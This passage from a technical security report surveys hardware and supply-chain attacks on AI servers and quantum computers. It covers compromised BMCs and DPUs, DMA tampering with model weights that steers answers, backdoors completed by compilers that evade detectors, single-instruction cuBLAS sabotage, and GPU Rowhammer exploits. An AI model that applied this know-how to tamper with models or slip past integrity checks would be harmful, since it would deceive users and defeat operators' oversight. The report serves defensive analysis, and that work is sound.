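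Kerner reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that Moore then disclosed 123 vulnerabilities across eight vendors in August 2026. On internal company networks, these flaws raised the share of BMCs that an attacker could enter without cracking a password from about 12 per cent to about a third. The internal figures come from customers of runZero, which Moore co-founded and which sells tools for finding such devices. They cover servers of all kinds, so they don't give a rate for the machines that run large AI models, whose operators presumably isolate them better than average. But Kerner reports that some of the exposed machines contain a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

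### The network processor

Cloud operators use data processing units (DPUs) to protect servers. A DPU can encrypt data and enforce security rules without interference from a customer who controls the server. Attackers can hide there effectively because the operator relies on the DPU for security and may have no comparable way to monitor it.

In their 2026 talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael showed how they bypassed Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a data processing unit (DPU). They then built what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that loads before the card's operating system. From there they attacked the memory of the server hosting the card.

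Reinstalling the server's own operating system erases neither the DPU's storage nor the BMC's. A compromised DPU may also handle the users' questions, the model's answers and, if the server loads its models over the network, the weights. Encryption between the user and the model program protects the questions and answers unless the DPU can access the server's memory, where the program has to decrypt them.

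### Direct memory access

Direct memory access (DMA) lets an attached device read and write a computer's memory by itself. Without it, the main processor would have to copy every byte that a GPU or network card needs, and would have little time for anything else. A network card can use DMA to write arriving data straight into the server's memory, and a GPU can read it from there. GPUs can also open parts of their own memory to other devices, so that data goes from the network card to the GPU without passing through main memory.

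A device with unrestricted DMA can read any unencrypted data in the server's memory and rewrite the programs there. The operating system is not involved in the transfer, so it normally has no record of the change. The BMC may have this ability too. Moore describes a 16-megabyte window through which an older HPE controller can read and write the server's memory without a login. In 2019, security researchers used the window to read the NotPetya malware's encryption keys from a server the malware had locked.

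The main safeguard is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between the devices and the memory. The operating system gives it a table for each device, listing the memory blocks that device may use. Suppose the DPU's table lists blocks 100 to 199, and the weights are in block 5,000. A request from the DPU for block 150 goes through, but if it requests block 5,000, the IOMMU finds no entry, refuses the request and signals an error. With the IOMMU off, or in a mode that passes addresses through unchanged, both requests succeed.

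Operators sometimes choose one of those settings deliberately because looking up addresses takes time, and direct transfers between network cards, drives and GPUs can run faster without it. Even an active IOMMU protects nothing until the start-up code or the operating system has filled in its tables, and anyone who controls the operating system can change them. heise online's *GPUBreach* describes an attack that starts by flipping bits in a GPU's memory and takes over the whole server with the IOMMU still on.

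The IOMMU also does not protect data that a device is allowed to handle. A compromised DPU that delivers model weights over the network can change them as it writes them to its permitted blocks of memory. An operator can catch this by hashing the weights once they are in memory and comparing the result with the published hash. However, if the DPU can reach the rest of the memory, it can wait for the comparison to finish and then change the weights.

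### Eclypsium's demonstration

Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents an attack of this kind on a running AI model, which the firm demonstrated in partnership with NVIDIA. Lyngaas (2026) was the first to report the attack, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, published by CNN on 29 October. Scripps News also ran the full article.

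According to Lyngaas, the attacker generally has to be on a network that gives access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. He does not list the settings, but NVIDIA's reply suggests they include restrictions on memory access. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory, and so alter the model's behaviour while it runs. This takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

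In one test, the researchers tampered with a model's weights remotely and greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the model's answer to a user's question about chest pain was to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack need not change the model file on the disk, so checking the file's hash would not reveal it, just as it would not reveal a trojan that swaps weights inside the chip. Restarting the model would presumably restore the original weights, but an attacker who still controls the DPU could repeat the change as quickly as before.

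Lyngaas does not name the model or give the probabilities before and after the tampering, so his account doesn't show how precise the tampering was. It also doesn't show whether the altered models got worse at unrelated questions, which a routine test might have detected.

In a passage quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), Eclypsium's report also suggests that a subtle change could bias a model that writes software towards "selecting an unsafe dependency", that is, using an insecure outside package. The change could also weaken the checks that a program is connected to the right server. These are hypothetical scenarios, whereas the Taiwan and chest-pain answers are actual results. Such flaws would be harder to spot than bad medical advice because programmers make the same mistakes without AI.

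NVIDIA called the scenarios hypothetical and told CNN they contained nothing new to the industry. Its spokesperson added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used".

Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring for AI data centres, so it benefits commercially from a frightening demonstration. Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA has a reason to play down an attack on its own platform, and a month earlier it had announced a security platform meant to guard against hardware attacks. Two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible. One, the hardware security instructor Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as any other DMA attack.

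His remark is consistent with NVIDIA's reply. The technique is old, and Eclypsium's contribution was to show that it can steer an AI model's answers. The two companies still disagree about how often operators leave the protections off, and neither gave CNN a figure. Geller reports that Eclypsium considers the host, the server's main computer with its operating system and graphics drivers, the easiest way in. An attacker might still prefer the DPU or the BMC because security software on the host would not detect the intrusion and reinstalling the operating system would not remove it.

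### Accelerator firmware and signatures

A GPU's firmware starts the chip, sets its clock speed and voltage, helps manage its memory, schedules work and reports errors. On NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, a small built-in processor called the GPU System Processor does much of this, including tasks the driver used to run on the CPU. The matrix arithmetic runs elsewhere on the chip, but firmware that manages memory may be able to reach a model's weights, and firmware that sets the voltage could lower it until some multiplications fail. If the same firmware also reports errors, it could omit these failures from its reports.

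The main protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer has a secret private key, and each device holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite. The process has three steps:

1. The manufacturer computes the hash of the finished firmware file and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
2. At start-up, the device computes the hash of the file it is about to run.
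3. The device uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to this hash, and refuses to run the file if it doesn't.

Signature verification detects altered firmware because any change to the file changes its hash, and nobody can produce a valid signature for the new hash without the private key. A GPU that doesn't verify signatures will run malicious firmware. The attack in *FAARM* relies on this weakness in Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs verify signatures, so the same method would not work on them without another flaw.

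Such flaws occur in the code that checks firmware. Binarly, which also sells firmware security, found two of them in Supermicro's BMCs (CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007). They allow an attacker to install malicious firmware images and leave an implant that is hard to remove. Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, describes how "a small mistake in validation logic" turns into lasting access. Such a mistake need not involve the cryptography. Suppose a firmware file lists its own sections and the device uses that list to decide what to hash. Someone who can edit the list could direct the check to an untouched copy of the code while the device runs an altered one.

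A device can also accept firmware that is genuine but out of date. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to reinstall it and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, some devices keep a counter that can only go up and refuse firmware with a version number below it.

An attacker who stole the manufacturer's private key could, without exploiting a flaw, sign any firmware and have it accepted by every device that trusts the key. The attacker would still need a way to install the firmware, such as a compromised BMC, a repair workshop or an intercepted shipment. Replacing the key is slow because the matching public key is in permanent memory. Some chips can store several keys and retire one, but someone has to make the change on each device, and a chip with a single key cannot revoke it. The owner can still detect the forgery by comparing the firmware's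 hash with those of the manufacturer's released versions, and can do this remotely through attestation.

A malicious update from the manufacturer's release process would pass even that comparison. An insider, or an intruder in the firmware build system, could add malicious code before the firmware is signed. The signature would then be valid, and the hash would match the official one.

Such an update to BMCs could affect several brands at once. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the companies whose controllers can contain AMI's firmware. Kerner makes a similar point about OpenBMC, an open-source project whose code runs in Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField cards. One flaw that Moore found in OpenBMC lets an attacker log in as any user and affects every product built on that code. Anyone can inspect open-source code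 for a planted change, which is harder with AMI's, but a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake can go unnoticed in either.

Operators can reduce the risk by installing an update on a few machines and monitoring them before installing it everywhere. During the trial, the other machines keep the flaws the update was meant to fix, and a payload triggered by a date could stay dormant until the trial ends.

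## Drivers, compilers and corrupted GPU memory

A model passes through a compiler, a maths library and a driver on its way from the file to the chip. All three run above the firmware, and each can change the model's answers while the stored weights still match those the developer published.

### Between the model file and the chip

A model file contains the weights and a description of the operations to perform on them. The compiler translates those operations for the chip, merging or reordering steps to make them run faster. For the most common operations, especially matrix multiplication, the program usually calls ready-made code from a maths library, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

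The driver runs with full kernel privileges. It reserves GPU memory, moves data in and out, and submits work to the GPU. It also maintains the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations and so prevent one program from accessing another's data.

A neuron with weights 2 and 3 should output 5 for the input (1, 1). An altered compiler could produce code that uses the constant 9 in place of the second weight, giving 11. An altered library could leave the loop before the second multiplication and return 2. An altered driver could make the program's address for the weights point to an altered copy containing 2 and 9, which also gives 11. The model file has the right fingerprint in all three cases, and in the first two the weights in GPU memory are also correct.

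An operator can compare installed software with the hashes its supplier published. As with firmware, this check misses tampering in the supplier's build system and changes made to code in memory after it loads. cuBLAS is also proprietary, so a customer cannot rebuild it from source and compare the two versions.

### A backdoor that the compiler completes

The FINN-Tro attack on FPGA accelerators required an altered compiler. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that uses the official compiler, with only the model's supplier being dishonest. The supplier builds a model that does not respond to the trigger, and normal compilation turns it into one that does.

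Compilation can change a model's output because computers round after every step and a compiler may reorder the steps. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and subtracting 2,048 leaves 0. If the compiler swaps the two steps, the result is 1. Neither version contains a mistake, and in a model nobody has tampered with, such differences rarely affect the answer. A dishonest supplier could look for weights that place a neuron so close to a threshold that only the compiled version crosses it.

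Four leading backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with the models before compilation. The trigger had no effect at that stage but worked every time after compilation. The compiled and uncompiled models always gave the same predictions on ordinary inputs, so a customer who compared them on such inputs would have seen no sign of the backdoor. The attack worked with several combinations of compiler and hardware.

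Like HAMLOCK, this attack hides half of the backdoor outside the model file, but it does not need a malicious chip, as HAMLOCK does, or any other accomplice. It also undermines the common practice of having a security team scan a model when it arrives, before engineers compile it. The security team would have to scan the compiled model, separately for each compiler and chip in use.

### One altered instruction in a maths library

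In *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), researchers who had gained control of an RTX A6000 workstation GPU's memory searched the cuBLAS library for the single instruction that would do the most harm if altered. They concentrated on branches, the instructions that decide which piece of code runs next. The library contained 5,436 candidates, and they found the most damaging one in under two hours, with fewer than 100 test runs.

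Changing that one branch cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The classifiers choose among a thousand classes, so random guessing would score about the same. The researchers had searched using only AlexNet, but the change also worked on the other four classifiers because all five used the same library. Running times changed by less than 7 per cent.

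The researchers call this much stealthier than tampering with weights, because users cannot inspect the code on the GPU. Anyone would still notice a classifier that is almost always wrong, even if the cause were hidden. Their experiment shows that changing one instruction in a shared library can disable many models at once, but not that it can make them give an answer the attacker chooses. Someone who controlled the driver could make the same change more easily, because the driver already has access to all of the GPU's memory.

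### Rowhammer

The researchers had gained that control through Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read one bit, the chip has to open the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. The chip refreshes the charge in every row many times a second. But if a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a nearby row can lose so much charge that its bit flips, even though the program never wrote to that row.

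Manufacturers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers evade them by also opening many decoy rows.

Rowhammer is a run-time attack, not a supply-chain one. The attacker runs an ordinary program on a shared GPU, and the attack can work even if every supplier was honest. It is relevant here because it shows how much damage one altered bit can do, and a trojan, malicious firmware or a tampered driver could alter the same bit much more easily.

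Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card. They attacked an RTX A6000, which uses GDDR6, a type of memory common in graphics and workstation cards. They searched four of its memory banks, taking about 30 hours per bank, and found eight flips. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory.

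### What one bit does to a weight

Eight flips in four banks sounds harmless, but a great deal depends on where they fall. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary positive numbers, the value is

2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its fraction is 0 and its exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, or 30. The value becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would give about 0.5005 and hardly affect the model.

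The top exponent bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, which includes most weights, so the damage usually requires a flip from 0 to 1. Most flips in GDDR6 memory go in that direction. A neuron with a weight of 32,768 produces an output so large that its neighbours' outputs barely matter, and the error passes through the later layers to the answer.

Lin and colleagues tested four of their bit flips on five image classifiers. The two flips that hit the top exponent bit reduced average accuracy from 71.26 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. ResNet50, the most accurate of the five, fell from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent with one of these flips and to 0.02 per cent with the other. The other two flips hit the fraction, and no model lost as much as 0.1 percentage points.

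The attackers could not choose which weight they hit. They moved the victim's data to a new position before each of 50 attempts and reported the largest loss of accuracy, although eight attempts were enough on average to destroy almost all of it. Models with 32-bit weights were not damaged because none of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit. An 8-bit integer weight is less vulnerable because one flip can change it by at most half of its range.

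Random bit flips only ruin a model, but an attacker who knows which bits to change may need only a few flips to control its behavior. Among the studies that the Toronto group cites, Coalson and colleagues (2025) used at most 25 chosen flips to make language models answer requests they should refuse, and Li and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into a neural network with one. These results and CacheTrap suggest that a small trojan or a brief memory access, such as the one in Eclypsium's demonstration, could be enough to control a model.

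### From one bit to the whole server

Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). They target the GPU's page tables instead of model weights.

A page table entry consists mostly of an address. If one bit of that address flips, the entry points somewhere else. The attackers arrange the memory so that the altered entry points to another page table used by their own program. The program can then rewrite its own entries and reach everything in the GPU's memory, including other users' models. Each entry also has a field that marks whether its address is in the GPU's memory or the server's main memory, so the program can reach main memory the same way.

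Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer*. Bits flipped on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, at an average of about 1,000 flips per gigabyte, and on none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. This is the best evidence that the original result was not due to a single faulty card. Once the researchers had found a suitable weak bit, their program took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to the server's main memory.

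In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues corrupted the page directory, the level of the address system above the page tables. Tom's Hardware reports that they caused 202 bit flips on an RTX A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

Both attacks can reach the host only if the IOMMU, which restricts devices' access to main memory, is off. That is the default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Turning it on blocks this route to the host, but the attacks can still tamper with data on the GPU.

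GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU by exploiting the driver. The driver and the GPU exchange messages through a region of main memory that the IOMMU has to leave open to the GPU. *GPUBreach* identifies dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses a value from this region without checking it. In one case, a false message length makes the driver write past the end of a buffer and overwrite its own data, and from there the attacker can take over the operating system. The IOMMU doesn't stop the attack, even though it works correctly, because the GPU accesses only memory it is allowed to use.

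These driver flaws matter more for supply-chain security than the bit flips do. They don't depend on the memory chips, and Lin, Yan and colleagues found that the flaws could be exploited on a range of driver versions, regardless of GPU model. They confirmed this on an L4 data-centre card, simulating the bit flip because they could not cause a real one. A GPU with a trojan or malicious firmware could presumably send the same false messages without Rowhammer. The researchers recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted.

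A customer who takes over a rented server this way could also try to plant firmware for the next customer, as in Cloudborne, turning the run-time attack into a supply-chain compromise.

### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA's first answer to these attacks was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside the data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the RTX A6000 stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. With these, the memory controller can repair one flipped bit, and can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look exactly like one flip somewhere else, in which case the controller flips a fourth, correct bit and the log shows a successful correction.

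ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, which produced only isolated bit flips. But it takes up about 6 per cent of the memory, and it slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent in Lin and colleagues' 2025 tests. Many operators leave it off. The same researchers found two cloud providers that rented out affected cards with ECC disabled by default.

GPUThor, published in August 2026, hammers the memory much harder. On the A6000 it caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC off, the researchers found roughly 189,000 flips in four banks on each of four card models. These included 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. Multiple flips this close together were rare, but an attacker needs only one such case in the right place.

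The researchers then turned ECC on for an A6000, the only one of the four cards in their own laboratory. Spending about a day on each bank, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it repaired wrongly. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If errors came about once an hour and each recovery took 20 minutes, a card would be out of service for more than five hours a day.

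They used the wrongly repaired error and the driver flaws from GPUBreach to take over the server with both ECC and the IOMMU on. They could also exploit detected errors, but only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

Under NVIDIA's rules, a card counts as defective after nine detected errors in one bank, and the test card reached that point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues warn that owners could abuse this to get free replacements. An attacker with an accomplice in a repair workshop could also abuse it, because the accomplice would have a reason to replace a sound card that appears faulty.

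The experiments cover the following cards.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Cards tested without bit flips | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | A100, laptop RTX 3080 | Not attempted |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 | 8 RTX 6000 Ada | With IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | – | With IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, L4 | With IOMMU on |
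| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, laptop RTX 3080, Ada workstation cards | With ECC and IOMMU on |

All the cards with flips use GDDR6. The largest AI models run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, and none of these attacks flipped a bit in the two such cards tested, the A100 and the A30. But laboratory equipment has produced flips in an older generation of this memory, HBM2, after about 20,000 openings of a row, compared with about 12,000 for the A6000. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips switch it on automatically. This correction can hide single flips, but several flips close together could still get through.

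NVIDIA's advice has changed with the evidence. In July 2025 it recommended turning on ECC, and it gave Hu and colleagues the same advice. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates the next notice to 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, says the notice advises operators to combine ECC with an active IOMMU, use data-centre products where security matters most, review who shares a GPU with whom, and monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. According to OSG, ECC alone is not a complete defence, and a driver update cannot fully fix a hardware weakness.

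Using an IOMMU is sound advice, but it blocks the GPUBreach route only if NVIDIA also repairs the driver. Monitoring also has limits. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a wrongly repaired error does not trigger replacement of the faulty row. Checks on the arithmetic can catch some of the corruption that the memory fails to report.

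### Accelerators in small devices

An attacker may not need to flip any bits to exploit the smaller accelerators in phones, cameras and industrial equipment. *Speed Kills*, a study from May 2026, examines the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged program tricks a component with broad access into acting on its behalf. An application is not allowed to read the operating system's memory, but the accelerator may be able to, and it often cannot distinguish one program's memory from another's. If the software between them passes on an address without checking it, the application can use the accelerator to read or overwrite data that the application could not access directly.

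The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to help work out how each accelerator handles memory. They applied it to seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six. The affected accelerators are in more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. These figures include all hardware with the weakness, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

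The weaknesses come from the design of the accelerators and their software, and nothing suggests that anyone planted them. But a supplier who wanted a backdoor could deliberately make the same kind of omission, and a single accelerator design would carry it into many manufacturers' products.

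## How faulty quantum control hardware produces wrong results

A quantum computer has the same weak points as an ordinary server, such as firmware, drivers and memory errors. Because its gates are carried out by analogue signals, a faulty component can also spoil a calculation by sending a signal that is slightly too strong, too long or too noisy. Such an error may go unnoticed in a test of a single gate but ruin a program of a hundred gates.

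### How a pulse turns a qubit

Physicists picture the state of a qubit as an arrow from the centre of a globe to its surface. The qubit always reads 0 if the arrow points to the north pole and always reads 1 if it points to the south pole. Anywhere else, the reading is random, with odds that depend on the latitude. Longitude does not affect an immediate reading, but later gates can turn a difference in longitude into a difference in latitude.

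A microwave pulse turns the arrow about an axis through the equator. *Characterizing Noise in Controlling Superconducting Qubits* (2025) describes how each property of the pulse affects the turn. The phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle, selects the axis. The amplitude sets how fast the arrow turns, and the duration sets how long it turns. The frequency has to match the qubit's own, or the axis tilts away from the equator and the arrow misses its target.

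The angle of the turn, θ, is therefore the speed multiplied by the duration. For a qubit that starts at 0, the probability of reading 1 afterwards is sin²(θ/2), as *Entanglement and Quantum Error Correction with Superconducting Qubits* (2013) explains. A half turn (θ = π) gives sin²(π/2) = 1, so the qubit is certain to flip. To find the right amplitude, operators send pulses of fixed length at different amplitudes and see which one produces a half turn.

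Van Dijk, Kawakami and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of classical control electronics on qubit fidelity*, calculated how accurate the electronics must be for a gate to reach 99.9 per cent fidelity, a measure of how closely it matches the ideal gate. They chose this target because error correction needs about 99 per cent fidelity over a full cycle, which typically has ten operations. The calculation is for single-electron spin qubits, but the results for single-qubit gates also apply to superconducting qubits.

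| Property of the pulse | What it controls | Error that by itself lowers a half turn to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Speed of the turn | 2% |
| Duration | Length of the turn | 2% |
| Phase | Direction of the axis | 1.8 degrees |
| Frequency | Tilt of the axis | 3% of the turning rate, or 0.3 MHz for a pulse that turns the qubit at 10 MHz |

A frequency error does more harm while a qubit waits for its next gate than during a gate. If the wait lasts as long as ten half turns, the tolerance shrinks from 3 per cent of the turning rate to 0.2 per cent. By the same formulas, an oscillator that is off by 1 per cent of the turning rate reduces fidelity by only 0.01 per cent in each half turn but by about 2.5 per cent in each such wait. A tester who ran gates back to back would hardly notice the fault.

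### How a small error grows

Suppose an altered pulse generator makes every pulse 0.64 per cent too strong. A half turn is π radians, so each flip goes too far by δ = 0.02 radians. After 100 flips the qubit should be back at 0. Each pulse adds its excess in the same direction, so after N pulses the arrow is Nδ away from where it should be, and the probability of a wrong reading is

sin²(Nδ/2)

After one pulse this is sin²(0.01), or 0.0001. After 100 pulses it is sin²(1), or about 0.71.

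Physicists call an error that repeats in the same direction on every pulse a coherent error. If each pulse were instead equally likely to go 0.02 radians too far or stop 0.02 short, most of the errors would cancel. After N pulses with an error of δ radians per pulse, the average probability of a wrong reading would be (1 − cosᴺδ)/2, which is about 0.01 for 100 pulses.

| Pulses | Wrong readings, constant error | Wrong readings, random sign |
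|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.010 |
| 157 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| 314 | 0.00 | 0.030 |

The constant error disappears at 314 pulses because the excess rotation has added up to a full turn, so a test sequence of that length would not detect it.

A single-gate fidelity figure does not distinguish constant errors from random ones. In van Dijk and colleagues' example, which uses a 2-millivolt pulse, a constant error of 14 microvolts and random noise of 14 microvolts each reduce the fidelity of one gate by 0.0125 per cent. Two generators with the same rating could therefore give very different results in a long program.

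The figure of 0.71 is a worst case, because real programs turn qubits about different axes and part of the excess cancels. Calibration is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Repeating a pulse many times magnifies a constant error, so operators can measure it and correct the amplitude. If a generator were always 0.64 per cent too strong, they would cancel the error by setting it 0.64 per cent lower.

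To last, an alteration therefore has to behave differently during calibration and during use. It could include a trigger that, for example, activates only during long programs. It could also exploit a calibration shortcut, in which operators measure the amplitude for a half turn and calculate the amplitudes for other angles from it. The calculation works only if the output rises in proportion to the setting, so a generator that was accurate for half turns but slightly too strong for smaller ones would pass calibration and fail in use. Ordinary mixers can also respond unevenly, so an engineer who found the fault would have an innocent explanation for it.

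### Heat that looks like noise

Microwave lines also carry noise in the form of thermal photons, small packets of energy that any warm object gives off. The average number in a line at frequency f and temperature T is

n = 1/(exp(hf/kT) − 1)

where h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a 5 GHz line, hf/k is 0.24 degrees. At 20 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero (20 millikelvin), the exponent is 12 and n is about 0.000006. At 100 millikelvin, the exponent is 2.4 and n is about 0.1. Making the line five times warmer produces about 16,000 times as many photons.

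An attenuator reduces thermal noise along with the signal, but it also adds noise that depends on its own temperature. Suppose 0.1 photons arrive from a stage at 100 millikelvin and the attenuator lets through 1 per cent. At 20 millikelvin, it passes on 0.001 photons and adds almost none. If a poor thermal contact keeps it at 100 millikelvin, it adds 0.099 photons, and the qubit chip receives as much noise as if the attenuator were not there. It still weakens the pulses by the correct amount, so a test of signal strength would not show the problem.

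Photons at the qubit's own frequency can flip it. Photons at the frequency of the readout resonator, often around 7 GHz, shift the qubit's frequency slightly while they are present. They come and go at random, so the arrow's longitude drifts by an unpredictable amount, which is called dephasing. A 7 GHz resonator holds about 0.04 photons on average at 100 millikelvin, compared with 0.00000005 at 20 millikelvin.

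The operator would see qubits lose their information sooner than they should. Impurities in the chip, stray radiation or a loose clamp can have the same effect, and checking the attenuator means warming the refrigerator and cooling it again, which takes days. But an attacker cannot use random noise to choose a wrong answer, and the noise makes the machine worse at everything, including the operator's own tests.

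### Altering the pulse data

The FPGA in the control electronics stores a numerical description of every pulse. A machine with five qubits and five types of gate needs 25 descriptions (Das, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2024, *Investigating impact of bit-flip errors in control electronics on quantum computation*). Google's 53-qubit Sycamore processor used more than 30 FPGAs and over 200 converters that turn the stored numbers into signals. Anyone who supplies or services this equipment could change the numbers.

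The researchers simulated three small IBM machines and flipped one bit at a time in the stored pulse amplitudes and phases. The amplitude is a floating-point number, like many neural network weights. One flip in the exponent made the pulse for a Hadamard gate, which puts a qubit halfway between 0 and 1, about four billion times weaker, so the gate did practically nothing. Flips in the exponent and the first bits of the fraction increased the deviation from the expected output probabilities by up to about 200 per cent, while flips in the remaining bits had little effect.

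That last result may not hold for long programs, because Das and colleagues tested basic gates. In their example Hadamard pulse, flipping the seventh bit of the fraction raises the amplitude by 0.5 per cent, which adds 0.008 radians to a quarter turn. After 100 such pulses about the same axis, the reading would be wrong about 15 per cent of the time, according to the formula for coherent errors.

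One proposed defence stores three copies of the most important bits in place of the least important ones and takes a majority vote. This cut the increase in deviation to below 40 per cent, though it increased deviation by up to 5 to 7 per cent when there was no fault. Voting helps against faults caused by heat, radiation or an unstable power supply, but not if the firmware writes the same wrong value to all three copies.

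An attacker can also alter pulses without access to the controller. Some platforms let users define a custom gate and attach their own pulses to it. *Security Attacks Abusing Pulse-level Quantum Circuits* (Xu and Szefer, 2024) describes attacks that change the pulses but leave the gate's description alone, for example by tampering with a public code repository or a compiler. In one example, two flips in a row should cancel out. If the attacker shifts the frequency of one flip's pulse so that the qubit no longer responds to it, only the other flip takes effect and the result is reversed.

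Xu and Szefer demonstrated attacks that use altered pulses, both on IBM's 127-qubit ibm_osaka machine and in simulation. The tests are evidence that such attacks work on real hardware, but the pulses were altered in the user's program. Xu and Szefer leave attacks through altered infrastructure, such as a compromised controller, to future research.

Pulse settings are also hard to check by hashing because there is no fixed version to compare them with. They differ from qubit to qubit and change with each calibration, sometimes every few hours. *Measuring Control-Plane Openness in Near-Term Quantum Computing* (Malarchick, 2026) reports that IBM removed pulse-level control from all its machines on 3 February 2025. This protects users from tampered pulse code, but it also stops them from running pulse experiments that might reveal a faulty controller.

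Pulses meant for one qubit can disturb another. In *QubitHammer* (2025), researchers sent pulses to up to 126 qubits of IBM's ibm_brisbane machine and changed the state of the victim's one qubit. They repeated the attack on two other IBM machines. Like Rowhammer, this is a run-time attack by another user sharing the hardware. Xu and Szefer wrote in 2024 that providers did not yet support sharing a quantum processor between users. A malicious controller would not need shared access, because it already drives every qubit.

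### The rest of the signal path

Dilution refrigerators also often come from outside vendors, according to *A First Order Survey of Quantum Supply Dynamics and Threat Landscapes*. The effects in the following table are inferred from how the parts work, not from tampering experiments.

| Part | Normal job | What an alteration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | Carry pulses and readout tones | Reflect part of a pulse, so that an echo turns the qubit further; let in outside interference |
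| Attenuators | Weaken pulses and thermal noise | Add thermal photons; change the strength of every pulse |
| Circulators | Let the readout tone out and keep noise from travelling back | Let amplifier noise reach the qubits |
| Amplifiers | Strengthen the readout tone | Add noise to the readout; send noise back towards the qubits |
| Cryogenic control chips | Generate pulses inside the refrigerator | Distort pulses when a trigger fires; warm the stage they sit on |
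| Refrigerator controllers | Run pumps, valves and heaters, and report temperatures | Warm the qubits while reporting a normal temperature; shut the machine down |

Cables, attenuators and circulators contain no logic, so someone who altered them could degrade a quantum computer's performance but couldn't easily make it produce wrong results only at chosen times. If an altered part changes the strength of the pulses, the change is usually constant and calibration removes it. If it adds noise, the operator sees that noise in every measurement of how long the qubits keep their information.

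The cryogenic control chip and the refrigerator controller are more worrying because both can run code or contain a trojan. A compromised refrigerator controller could raise the temperature from 20 to 50 millikelvin during one customer's program while still reporting 20. The average number of thermal photons in a 5 GHz line would rise more than a thousandfold, to about 0.008. A thermometer that does not depend on the controller would reveal the temperature change.

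Cryogenic control chips shorten the wiring between the electronics and the qubits, which will matter more as machines grow. Any circuitry an attacker adds to one must produce little heat. Van Dijk and colleagues put the cooling power of existing refrigerators at about 1 watt at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the coldest stages can remove far less. The operator could therefore detect a trojan that drew noticeable power by the heat it produced, but cloud customers cannot measure that heat.

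### Classifications of quantum trojans and faults

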